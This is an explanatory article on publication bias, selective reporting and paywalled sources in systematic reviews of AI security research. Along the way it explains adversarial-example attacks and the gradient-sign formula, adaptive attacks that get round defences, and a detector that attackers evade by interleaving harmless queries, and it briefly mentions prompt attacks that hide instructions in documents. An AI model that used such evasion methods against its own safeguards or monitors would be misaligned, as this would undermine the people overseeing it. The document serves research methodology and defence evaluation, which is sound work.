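# Publication bias and paywalled sources in systematic reviews of AI security research

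## What a systematic review of AI security does, and where evidence drops out

A systematic review is a literature review that follows a stated procedure for finding, selecting and summarising studies, so that others can repeat it. In AI security, the studies are mostly experiments in which researchers attack a machine-learning system, or build a defence and attack that, and report how often the attack worked. People who must choose a defence or write a standard rely on reviews because there are far too many experiments to read. But even a careful review can mislead. Researchers leave some failed experiments unpublished, publishers keep some papers behind paywalls, and some reviews repeat a defence's first result after other researchers have overturned it.

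### Attacks and defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make machine-learning systems fail or leak information, and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the model, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative systems such as chatbots, the report adds prompt attacks, in which the attacker writes instructions to get round the developer's restrictions or hides instructions in a document the system will read.

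Evasion is the plainest example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda and an image classifier, a program that learns from labelled pictures how to label new ones. They shifted the pixel values by the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, too little for a person to notice. The classifier labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

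The shifts are not random. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would increase the model's error, and then move every pixel a small distance $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the image, $x$ the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the error that training reduces. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a simple linear model. The attack changes each pixel value by no more than $\epsilon$, but an image has many thousands of pixel values and their effects add up. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, its output moves by $\epsilon m n$. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects mostly cancel.

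The same paper contains an early defence, adversarial training, in which the developer mixes attacked images into the training data. This reduced the share of attacked test images that a handwritten-digit network misclassified from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### How researchers measure success

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for compressed neural networks, contains the usual formula:

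$$ACC^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(C(\mathcal{A}(x_i)) = y_i\big)$$

The attack $\mathcal{A}$ alters each of the $N$ test inputs $x_i$, and the formula counts how often the classifier $C$ still gives the correct label $y_i$. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used. Adversarial training raised the digit network's robust accuracy from 10.6% to 82.1%, but only against that one attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, who had broken many defences, warn in their methods guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that Goodfellow's method was never meant as a strong test and that many defences stop it almost completely.

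Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. Papers differ in what they count as an attempt, so the rate isn't always 100% minus robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and still gets 45 of those right under attack. Its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if the researchers count only the 90 images that the model first got right, and 55% if they count every wrong answer among the 100. If the attack succeeds only when the model gives one particular wrong label, such as "gibbon", the rate may be far lower on the same images. A reviewer who copies success rates into a table without checking the denominator will find differences between papers that have nothing to do with the attacks.

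Both measures also depend on the threat model, which specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that the defence is meant to withstand. In a typical threat model for images, the attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker may have complete knowledge of the attacked model (white-box access) or may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs (one form of black-box access).

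An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. Existing attacks were tuned to older defences and can fail against a new one even if it is insecure. Some defences, for example, distort the calculation an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. The standard attack then fails even though images that fool the model still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can find them another way, for instance by attacking a similar undefended model and using the resulting images against the defended one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore treats an attempt at an adaptive attack as a necessary part of any paper that proposes a defence.

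### Why a defence is harder to establish than an attack

A claim that a defence works covers every attack that the threat model permits. A claim that an attack works needs one success. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" for this reason, and their formal definition makes the difference visible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' : \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x')\big)\Big]$$

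For each input $x$, the definition takes the altered version $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ that causes the model $f$ the largest loss $L$, then averages that loss over inputs. Researchers usually can't compute this maximum exactly, so they try some attacks and record the worst result they find. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and further attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, if two attacks each succeed on a different half of the test images, robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can use both.

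If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes does not refute that claim, though it may show that the claim has little practical value. A single successful attack also does not establish the general claims that some attack papers make, such as that a method works on many models. A mathematical proof can rule out every permitted attack, but usually only for the inputs examined and for models designed to allow such proofs.

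A failed attack in a review's evidence may mean that the defence is sound or that the researcher applied the attack badly. Carlini and colleagues report that bad application is very often the reason, and that other researchers quickly overturn most published defences. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, likewise describes evaluation as error-prone and biased towards overestimating robustness. The ranking tests every model with the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, and is also open to adaptive attacks submitted by outsiders. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it remains the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. It is one source of re-tests, meaning later evaluations of a published defence or attack, usually by other researchers and under stricter conditions.

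### The size of the literature and the kinds of review

Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that many researchers used as a guide to the field. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, he stopped updating it in September 2025, and a research group at the university has continued it automatically from a starting point of 13,697 entries. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 newer papers, about eight a day, for a total of 16,503. The total is approximate because a statistical classifier picks the newer papers and the group lists everything that scores 40% or more, including some marginal work, such as a comparison of quantum methods for detecting attacks on power systems. The continuation covers only arXiv, a server for preprints, which need not have passed peer review.

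In a broader count, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation. ETO puts these at 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles. That total excludes work in other languages and anything published after 2024.

The AI security literature is too large to read in full, so most people learn about it through reviews, which differ in how their authors choose what to cover. In a narrative survey, the authors select papers by their own judgement and explain how the field fits together. The NIST report resembles one in this respect. Its authors drew on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and they say they did not attempt an exhaustive survey. This approach suits a guide to vocabulary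 but is a poor basis for estimating how often defences work, because readers cannot tell which failures the authors never saw.

A systematization-of-knowledge paper, a genre common at security conferences, arranges existing work under a new framework and sometimes re-tests it. Despite the name, some authors rely on their knowledge of the field instead of a systematic search, so the reader has to check the methods section.

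A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. It is often part of a systematic review, but either can be done without the other. Averaging makes sense only if the studies measured much the same thing, which is often not true of robust accuracies from different datasets, attacks and values of $\epsilon$.

*Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) is a systematic review without a meta-analysis. Mohus and Li asked what attacks and defences exist for systems that learn from unlabelled data. They searched three databases and arXiv, filtered the results against written criteria, scored the quality of the remaining papers and grouped the findings by theme. They ended with 86 papers. They also compared their review with four earlier surveys, and judged three of them not systematic and one only partly systematic.

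### One failed defence on its way to a review

A hypothetical doctoral student builds a filter that slightly blurs every image before a classifier receives it. Under a standard attack, her model has a robust accuracy of 68%. She then writes an adaptive attack that accounts for the blurring, and accuracy falls to 3%. Other people will have the same idea for a defense, so it would help them to know that hers failed. For the result to reach them through a systematic review, it has to pass nine stages: the experiment itself, writing up, submission, acceptance, indexing, the reviewer's search, retrieval of the full text, inclusion and summary.

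Evidence can drop out at the very start. If the student never tries the adaptive attack, she has no failure to report, and she reports the 68% as a success. If she does try it, she may drop the project, or she may write a paper that includes the 68% and leaves out the 3%. Leaving out the 3% would be selective reporting, which means publishing only some of the results, runs or comparisons that a study produced. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-tested thirteen defences, guards against this by including the evaluation of every defence initially selected, whatever the outcome.

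Suppose instead that she writes an honest account. Her supervisor may advise her not to submit it, or conference referees may reject it because it offers no working method. Publication bias is the distortion that results when a study's chance of publication depends on what it found. Its effect on the published success rate depends on how much more likely successes are to be published than failures. Her account may still appear as a thesis chapter or a preprint. Both are grey literature, the term for work outside journals and conference proceedings. Company and government reports are also grey literature.

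A surviving paper must then turn up in a search. The databases a reviewer uses may not index university theses, and a paper they do index may lack the words in the query. Before choosing a query, Mohus and Li listed 13 papers they already knew to be relevant and counted how many each trial query returned. Their widest query found 11 of the 13 (85%) but produced 121,004 records, more than they could screen. The query they chose found six (46%) and produced 2,704 records. They later followed references and citations from the papers they had selected, which can recover some of the rest. They acknowledge that their test list was small and informal, but few reviewers report such a figure at all.

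Next, the reviewer needs the full text. The abstract of the student's paper may mention only a "study of blurring as a defence", with the 3% in a table behind a paywall. Mohus and Li include "Paper is not available" in their reasons for exclusion. This rule applies to successes and failures alike, but it produces retrieval bias if unavailable papers differ from available ones, for instance if failed defences appear more often in venues to which few libraries subscribe.

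The reviewer controls the last two stages. Mohus and Li assessed each paper with 11 quality questions, awarded up to one point for each question, and excluded papers that scored below 5.5. Such a threshold keeps careless work out of a review, but it could also exclude a short, honest report of a failure that its author saw no reason to polish. The reviewer can still misrepresent a paper that passes by copying the 68% from the opening pages and missing the 3% further on.

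Reviewers who follow PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, draw a flow diagram that counts records at each stage, starting with those the search returned. The diagram does not count evidence lost before that point, such as an abandoned experiment or a thesis that no database indexes.

The remedies differ as well. Retrieval bias concerns papers that exist, so a reviewer can often get them through a library loan, a fee or a message to the author. A subscription doesn't help with publication bias, because there is no published paper to buy. The reviewer has to look for the work in the grey literature, ask researchers directly, or estimate what is missing. Selective reporting is the hardest of these to notice, because the reviewer has a complete paper, which may not reveal that the student ran a second attack. Released code helps because another researcher can run the missing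 test. Missing papers don't always bias the result. If they are missing for reasons unrelated to their findings, the smaller body of evidence makes the review's answer less precise but doesn't systematically tilt it towards success.

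## Planning: which results are likely to be unreported

Systematic reviewers write a protocol before they search, which fixes the question, the databases and the rules for including a study. They can also use it to record which results they expect to be missing and how the gap would bias the answer. Making this prediction early helps because a reviewer who has already seen the results may be tempted to explain away the awkward ones. The prediction rests on simple arithmetic and on evidence, much of it from neighbouring fields, about which studies researchers and referees discard.

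### How selection changes the success rate

Suppose that researchers try $N$ new defences and that a share $p$ of them work. A success reaches publication with probability $a$ and a failure with probability $b$. The published record then contains $Npa$ successes and $N(1-p)b$ failures. $N$ cancels, so the share of published papers that report a success is

$$S = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

In an invented example with 1,000 attempts, the true success rate is $p=0.2$, and the publication rate is $a=0.5$ for successes and $b=0.05$ for failures. This means 100 of the 200 successes and 40 of the 800 failures reach publication. A reviewer who finds all 140 papers and copies every result correctly will report a success rate of 71%, although the true rate is 20%.

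The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds, the number of successes per failure:

$$\frac{S}{1-S} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example, the true odds of success are 1 to 4. A success is ten times as likely to be published as a failure, so the published odds are 10 to 4. The size of this shift depends only on the ratio $a/b$. We can't work out $p$ from the published papers alone, because many combinations of $p$ and $a/b$ produce the same $S$.

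Publication bias arises when a referee rejects a paper about a failed defence but would have accepted an equally careful experiment with a better result. Rejecting the paper for a badly run experiment is justified, so a comparison meant to show bias has to be between equally careful studies.

The formula also depends on researchers knowing whether their defence worked, which in AI security is often doubtful. Suppose that, in the invented example, a quarter of the 800 failed defences look successful because researchers tested them with weak attacks. There are now 400 apparent successes, half of them real, and 600 recognised failures. If 200 of the apparent successes and 30 of the recognised failures are published, 87% of papers claim success. A reviewer who recovered every unpublished study would still find an apparent success rate of 40%, twice the true rate. Correcting the false successes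 requires re-testing the defences.

### Which way a review will err

When failures go unreported, defences look better than they are in a review of defences, and attacks look more reliable in a review of attacks, which makes systems seem more vulnerable. A review that covers both can therefore overstate security in some places and understate it in others.

Some failures are harder to publish than others. In *Position*, which calls for machine-learning venues to accept more negative results, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from existing methods that perform worse than people expected. They think results of the second kind are better regarded and published more often, and they include the discovery of adversarial examples among their cases. The doctoral student's report that her blurring filter failed is therefore hard to publish,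 because nobody has heard of the filter. If she had published the filter as a success, another researcher could probably have published the attack that broke it.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, sorts failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Many failed attacks belong in the last group, so an editor has some reason to be wary of them. But if nobody publishes failed attacks, a reader can't tell that an attack that worked on three models was tried on ten.

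A reviewer can set out these expectations before searching. The entries below are predictions to check.

| Result likely to be missing | Why it may go unreported | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| New defence that failed its author's own tests | It offers no working method | Defences look too successful |
| Attack that did not work | The fault may lie with the attacker | Attacks look too reliable |
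| Re-test in which a defence held | It confirms what was already claimed | Defences look too fragile |
| Sound defence that referees distrusted | They suspected an attack its author had not tried | Working defences look too rare |
| Defence inside a commercial product | Secrecy protects it | Unknown, as outsiders cannot tell whether it works |

### What researchers have measured

Measuring $a$ and $b$ directly requires a list of studies drawn up before anyone knew the results. Medicine has registers of clinical trials for this purpose. Machine learning has nothing similar in general use, so the closest direct measurement comes from health informatics, the study of computer systems in health care.

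*Publication and related biases in health services research* (Ayorinde, Williams et al., 2020) describes a study that followed trials of electronic health records registered in the United States between 2000 and 2008. Investigators had published 35 of the 38 trials with positive results (92%) and 12 of the 16 known to have neutral or negative results (75%), so $a/b$ was about 1.2. The difference between 92% and 75% was not statistically significant. The true success rate among these 54 trials was 70%, slightly below the published rate of 74%.

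Eight more trials were unpublished, and their results are unknown. If all eight had failed, $b$ would be 50% and the true success rate would be 61%. If all eight had succeeded, $a$ and $b$ would be almost equal. The sample is therefore not enough to determine how much $a$ and $b$ differ. People who register a trial may also be unusually willing to publish it.

Evidence from machine learning is less direct. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, screened the titles of about 5,100 articles from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals of bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. They found 55 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reached a negative conclusion about it. About a third of the 43 claimed that the new method was better overall, about a third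 that it matched the others and had a further advantage such as speed, and about a third only that it performed about as well. By contrast, five of the 12 articles that compared only existing methods named no clear winner.

The sample was neither random nor drawn from security research, and sorting the conclusions took judgement. More fundamentally, a high share of positive results doesn't prove bias unless one knows what share an unbiased record would contain, as Ayorinde and colleagues point out about similar counts in health research. Researchers often improve a new method until it works, so the 43 successes out of 43 may be partly due to persistence rather than bias.

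McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, came closer to separating these explanations. They studied attempts to replace standard numerical methods for fluid equations with faster neural networks. In a random sample from the wider literature on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. Their systematic review found 82 articles that compared speed with a standard method, and in 76 the authors claimed to have beaten it.

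Many of those wins were doubtful. Of the 76 articles, 60 compared their network with a slow or needlessly precise version of the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method did better in seven. A weak baseline makes these solvers look better than they are, just as a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

They also used a natural experiment. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular kind of solver, are known to be much slower than standard methods on these problems. McGreivy and Hakim therefore assumed that users of these networks knew they would lose a speed comparison, and checked how often their articles mentioned one. In a random sample of 60 such articles, five gave the comparison in the abstract (8%) and seven gave it anywhere (12%). Among the 76 articles with claimed wins, 61 gave it in the abstract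 (80%).

That gap probably overstates the effect, because every article in the group of 76 had to contain a speed comparison, while the 60 did not. It is still striking that only seven of the 60 articles mention an unfavourable comparison. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting, but not proof.

Some results never reach peer review. Lee cites a study of social science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers did not write up roughly two-thirds of the null results. If AI security is similar, searching for rejected papers will recover only some of the missing results, since most null results never became papers.

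Other claims about machine learning are arguments without counts to support them. Karl and colleagues argue that unpublished failures lead different groups to spend time and computing power on the same dead ends, and that referees use performance as a convenient stand-in for a paper's worth. Both claims are plausible, but Karl and colleagues don't measure how often either happens, and they say that rejections of their own papers had frustrated them. Borji (2017), in *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, makes a similar case for computer vision, the field in which adversarial examples first appeared, and reports the objection that more papers would make the good ones harder to find. Borji would not publish uninformative failures, such as a network that fails to learn because someone stopped training too early.

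The machine-learning evidence therefore supports a prediction about direction, but it doesn't provide a value of $a/b$ that a reviewer of AI security could adopt unchanged.

### More attack papers than defence papers

One reasonable objection is that AI security may suffer less from publication bias than other fields, because its researchers build their reputations by showing that things fail. A successful attack on a well-known defence is a negative result that people want to read about, and one paper that broke thirteen defences easily found an audience. If so, the published record should lean towards failure, at least for systems that many people care about.

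The most relevant figures come from *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang took 16 systematization papers on AI security and privacy, mostly from leading security conferences, and classified the works they cited. A work counted as an attack if its main contribution was a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if its main contribution was to prevent, detect or limit such exploitation. Zhang classified each work from its title and the citing passage, and checked the abstract if these left doubt. Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks and works in which neither attack nor defence was dominant. After duplicates were removed, 1,162 works remained, of which 644 were attacks and 518 were defences, or 1.24 attacks for each defence.

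The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varied by venue. Security venues had 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.10, while AI venues had 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. At two major security conferences, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ratios were 3.50 and 3.00. Defence papers outnumbered attack papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, where the ratios were 0.82 and 0.84. Computer-vision conferences, which Zhang groups with AI venues, had far more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 4.64 to 17. A search confined to security conferences would therefore probably return a different mix of attack and defence papers from one that includes machine-learning conferences.

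Zhang then added other surveys on topics such as deepfakes and chatbots. In the 15 for which Zhang reports a ratio, the mean was 2.15 attacks per defence. The appendix contains a sixteenth survey with both counts, 14 attacks and 68 defences, and including it lowers the mean to 2.03. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the imbalance. For example, a survey with four attacks per defence and another with four defences per attack have a mean ratio of 2.125, even if together they contain equal numbers of attacks and defences. Adding up the papers in all 16 surveys gives 641 attacks and 442 defences, a ratio of 1.45.

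Counting citations has further limits, several of which Zhang acknowledges. Researchers who write systematization papers choose what to cite, and their topic largely determines the balance between attacks and defences. One paper on black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while another, on mathematical proofs of robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 papers together cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio would be 1.10 without the black-box paper and 1.92 without the paper on proofs. A ratio that changes this much when one paper is removed is a poor estimate for the whole field, although 12 of the 16 papers cite more attacks than defences by the counts in Zhang's appendix.

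Attack and defence papers were about equally common until 2015, but attack papers were more common from 2016, with the widest gap in 2021. This suggests, as Zhang argues, that the imbalance is more than a passing stage in which researchers map the threats. The gap narrowed after 2022, but systematization papers take time to write and cite little recent work, so the narrowing may not be real.

Zhang also considers why attacks might be easier to publish than defences. Each new chatbot gives attackers a new target, while a defence has to survive attacks that its authors didn't design. Attack papers also often assume favourable conditions. In federated learning, for example, several parties train a model together and share only their model updates. Some attacks reconstruct private training data from these updates, but they work best when each update comes from a single training example, which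 is much easier than the usual case. Zhang cites later work showing that some of these threats are weaker than earlier papers had suggested. Reviewers should therefore expect published attack results to overstate the threat, because weak results go unpublished and strong ones come from favourable settings.

### The number of defences and their success rate

Zhang's ratio doesn't answer the objection that AI security researchers publish failures. It concerns how many defence papers exist, whereas a review of defences is usually meant to find out how often defences work. Defence papers can be scarce whatever the success rate. With the earlier invented numbers, 1,000 attempted defences produce 140 papers, of which 71% report success. If researchers had attempted only 100 defences, there would be 14 papers, and 71% of them would still report success.

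An attack paper can correct the record about one defence, but it gives a reviewer no information about ideas that researchers abandoned. Attackers also tend to choose well-known targets. If a well-known defence has failed, the failure is therefore probably in print somewhere, often in a different paper from the original claim, whereas the original claim may be the only published result on an obscure defence.

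### Do referees reject sound defences?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that referees now reject too many defences. So many published defences have failed that referees suspect incomplete testing even when they have no evidence of it. Authors rarely have time to run more tests during the review period, so referees reject the paper. Eykholt and colleagues add that researchers then lose motivation to improve defences. They support the argument with examples but don't count referee reports, so it is unclear how common such rejections are.

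Eykholt and colleagues' main example concerns the standard referees apply to attacks. A 2023 paper described how a hospital employee could view a patient's record without being flagged by the software that detects improper access. It assumed that the attacker knew how the software worked and had seen a large part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that the partial-knowledge version of the attack required knowledge of roughly 24,700 accesses in a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140. They conclude that referees accepted assumptions about the attacker that would not hold in a real hospital.

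They also tested a kind of defence that the usual standards leave out. An attacker building an adversarial example normally sends a model many slightly different versions of the same image, and a detector can watch for this. A standard white-box attack on a model with adversarial training succeeded in all 100 trials without the detector and in 7 with it; the detector caught the other 93. The attackers then adapted by placing harmless queries between the hostile ones. They succeeded in 25 trials with 35 rounds of harmless queries, and almost always succeeded with longer gaps.

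This defence fails against a patient attacker who guesses how many past queries the detector remembers, but it forces that attacker to send many more queries, which costs money and gives the operator time to react. A referee might accept it as a useful layer in a larger system but would reject it if they expected a secure model. A review limited to defences built into the model will exclude such work, so reviewers have to specify in the protocol which kind of protection the review covers.

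The effect of strict refereeing on a review depends on whether referees are suspicious of the right papers. In the invented example of 400 apparent successes, 200 are real. If referees accept half of each kind, they publish 100 real successes and 100 false ones. Suppose they become stricter and accept 30% of the real successes but only 10% of the false ones. They then publish 60 and 20, so the share that is real rises from 50% to 75%, but 40 fewer sound defences are published. If they instead accept 20% of each because they can't tell the two apart, the share stays at 50% and the review has fewer papers to draw on. Eykholt and colleagues in effect describe this last case. The long history of broken defences is a reason to think that referees' suspicion is often right, but nobody can tell how often without following up the rejected papers.

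### Work that companies keep to themselves

Companies run many of the systems that AI security aims to protect, and they have little reason to publish their defences because doing so helps attackers prepare. Zhang quotes a 2024 systematization paper on stealing models from phones and other devices, whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several types of theft. Companies may be keeping such defences secret, or nobody may have built them.

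The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. A company may keep quiet about a defence because it works or because it doesn't. It is therefore safest for the protocol to state that the review covers public defences and can't be used to judge how well commercial products are protected.

Some failures of commercial systems become public through people outside the company. Eykholt and colleagues discuss four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In one, outside researchers found source code and passwords that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had left exposed. In another, an outside group found the spam model's scores that Proofpoint, an email security company, was attaching to messages, and used them to train a copy of the model that they could attack. In a third, criminals fed fake faces to a Chinese identity check to issue false tax invoices.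 Only the fourth, a test of Kaspersky's malware detector, came from the company's own staff. A collection like this is useful evidence that certain attacks are possible, but it can't show how often they succeed, because it leaves out the attempts that companies stopped or never noticed.

Real attackers may also use methods that researchers don't study. Eykholt and colleagues cite an examination of a deployed detector of fraudulent web pages. It found a few inputs made to deceive the detector, and the attackers had used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any published adversarial attack.

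Ayorinde and colleagues summarise a survey of researchers who had evaluated information systems in health care. The researchers said that about half of their studies had been published in journals, proceedings or books. Their reasons for not publishing the others included lack of time, poor scientific quality, political or legal obstacles, and the study having been meant only for internal use. Fewer than one in five of those invited replied, so the proportions are unreliable, but the reasons would apply equally well to a company's security tests.

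A review can also miss results because they are published late. Ayorinde and colleagues count late publication as publication bias when the delay depends on the findings. If a company reports a successful defence at once and a breach some months later, a review that searches between the two reports will include only the defence. Repeating the search shortly before the review is published reduces this risk, and stating the final search date lets readers see which results were too recent to include.

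### Remedies before publication

Most of these losses would be easier to prevent than to repair, and the best-known preventive measure is the registered report. Researchers submit their question and methods before they run the experiment. If referees approve, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. This brings $a$ and $b$ in the formula close together.

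According to Lee, a 2021 comparison in psychology found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. If both groups had tested equally promising ideas, the odds formula would put $a/b$ at about 30. That is probably too simple, because researchers choose the format themselves and may use registered reports for ideas they are less sure about. The difference also includes failures that selective reporting turned into successes in the standard papers.

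Karl and colleagues noted in 2024 that registering experiments in advance had not caught on in machine learning, despite a NeurIPS workshop devoted to it. They attributed this to the speed of the field and researchers' need for flexibility. McGreivy and Hakim call on machine-learning journals and conferences to allow registered reports. Workload is another obstacle, because referees must review each registered report twice. Lee reports that submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026.

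A registered report would also need adjusting for AI security. Before the study starts, researchers can specify the threat model, the datasets and how much effort they will put into breaking a defence. They can't list every attack, because they design adaptive attacks as they learn how the defence behaves. The plan would have to let them add attacks, provided they report all of them.

Karl and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which referees first judge a paper without its results and see them later. This would stop a referee from rejecting a sound experiment because it failed. It would do less about authors, who may already know the outcome and decide not to submit. If social scientists leave most null results unwritten, the authors' decision could be the larger part of the problem.

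Karl and colleagues name two workshops for negative results: I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which met at NeurIPS and was still active in 2023, and one for research on language processing. They also mention an online journal for negative results that had become nearly inactive, and a special issue of a data-mining publication that had no successor. They don't report how many failures these outlets published, or whether reviewers found them. A reviewer of AI security research can search these outlets, but finding nothing there is little evidence of how many defences failed.

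A conference track for refutations would regularly publish papers that overturn earlier claims. Karl and colleagues propose a similar idea, special tracks for studies that repeat earlier work. A refutation track would help expose published defences that later fail, but AI security already reports these comparatively well. It would not help with defences that were never published, such as a filter that a student built but never wrote up in a paper. If the track accepted only successful refutations, it would also create a new bias, because re-tests in which a defence held would stay unpublished and defences would look more fragile than they are. A track that accepted repeat studies with either outcome would avoid this bias.

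None of these measures had become routine by 2026. In April of that year, Lee wrote that the infrastructure for publishing failures still had to be built, and proposed experiments to test its value but had not yet run them. Anyone planning a review now has to assume that the studies it will cover went through the usual selection for publication.

### Putting the prediction into the protocol

A reviewer can use the odds formula to work out in advance how much missing evidence would change the conclusion. Suppose a preliminary search finds 40 papers on some type of defence and 36 claim success. The published odds of success are 9 to 1, and dividing them by an assumed $a/b$ gives the odds among all attempts. The success rate among all attempts is then 90% if successes and failures are equally likely to appear, 75% if successes are three times as likely, 47% if they are ten times as likely and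 23% if they are thirty times as likely.

The trials of health records suggest a ratio near 1, and the psychology comparison suggests one near 30. Neither field is much like AI security, so the reviewer should use the whole range rather than pick one value. The calculation also assumes that every published success is real, though weak tests may have produced some of them.

The amount of work to plan depends on the review's purpose. An ordinary search, with a warning about missing failures, is enough for listing the defences that exist. A reviewer who wants to tell a hospital or a bank that this type of defence usually works needs to do more, because that claim holds at a ratio of three and fails at ten. The protocol should then include time to look for theses and preprints, write to authors asking what else they tried, and check each claimed success against later attacks. This may add weeks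 to the work, so it is better to agree on it before the search begins.

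## Searching: sources beyond indexed, peer-reviewed papers

Once the protocol is in place, the reviewer decides where to search and whether to accept work that has not passed peer review. Both decisions affect how many failures the review can include. If the doctoral student described her failed blurring filter only in her thesis, a search of journals and conference proceedings will miss it, whatever query the reviewer uses.

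### What each source adds and misses

Scopus and Web of Science are commercial indexes that cover many publishers and track citations between papers. IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library mainly hold the publications of the professional societies that run them. The other sources below contain more grey literature, and a reviewer usually has to search them one at a time.

| Source | What it adds | What it misses or makes difficult |
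|---|---|---|
| Scopus, Web of Science | Many publishers in one search, with citation links | Most theses and company reports, and some conferences |
| IEEE Xplore | IEEE conferences, including the Symposium on Security and Privacy | Other publishers' conferences, such as USENIX Security and NeurIPS |
| ACM Digital Library | ACM conferences, and a wider index that users can switch on | Full text of most work from other publishers |
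| arXiv | New work, some rejected work, and earlier versions of papers | Papers their authors never posted; no peer review |
| OpenReview | Rejected and withdrawn submissions to ICLR, with referees' comments | Rejected papers from most other conferences |
| Workshops | Small studies, including some negative results | Many workshops have no formal proceedings, so indexes lack them |
| Theses | Long accounts that may include experiments left out of papers | University and national catalogues need separate searches |
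| Code repositories | Test code, and users' complaints that they cannot reproduce a result | Owners can change or delete the contents |
| System cards (developers' accounts of a model and its tests) | Tests of commercial models | The company chooses what to report, and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests |
| Government institutes' reports | Tests by a body outside the company | They cover few models and may withhold details for security |

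A reviewer who relies on one index misses the papers that the index doesn't cover. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) is a systematic review of defences that use generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. The reviewers found 203 (70%) of its 289 publications through Scopus. They did not search Web of Science, preprints or grey literature, and acknowledge that they therefore can't rule out bias.

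arXiv keeps the earlier versions of each paper. If the student's first version reports the 3% robust accuracy and her final version leaves it out, a reviewer who compares the two can spot the omission. The drawback is the volume of papers. Carlini (2018) described his list of papers on adversarial examples as having more than 1,000 entries when he last updated the page in November 2019. It had more than 13,000 by the time Waseda University took over the updates.

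Reviewers usually look for company reports and blog posts with a general web search. According to *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (2021), reviewers who set out to cover grey literature relied on Google, and only 10% used a more specific source or method. Google returns far more results than anyone can read, so reviewers need a cutoff. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) stopped after 200 results and required at least four pages of text. In a review of defences, that length rule would exclude a two-page workshop report of a failure.

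### Rejected papers on OpenReview

OpenReview is a website that conferences use to manage peer review. ICLR makes rejected submissions and their reviews public after each year's decisions. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) draws on 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025. According to *PaperScorer* (2026), NeurIPS, ICML and the language-model conference COLM publish only accepted papers on the site.

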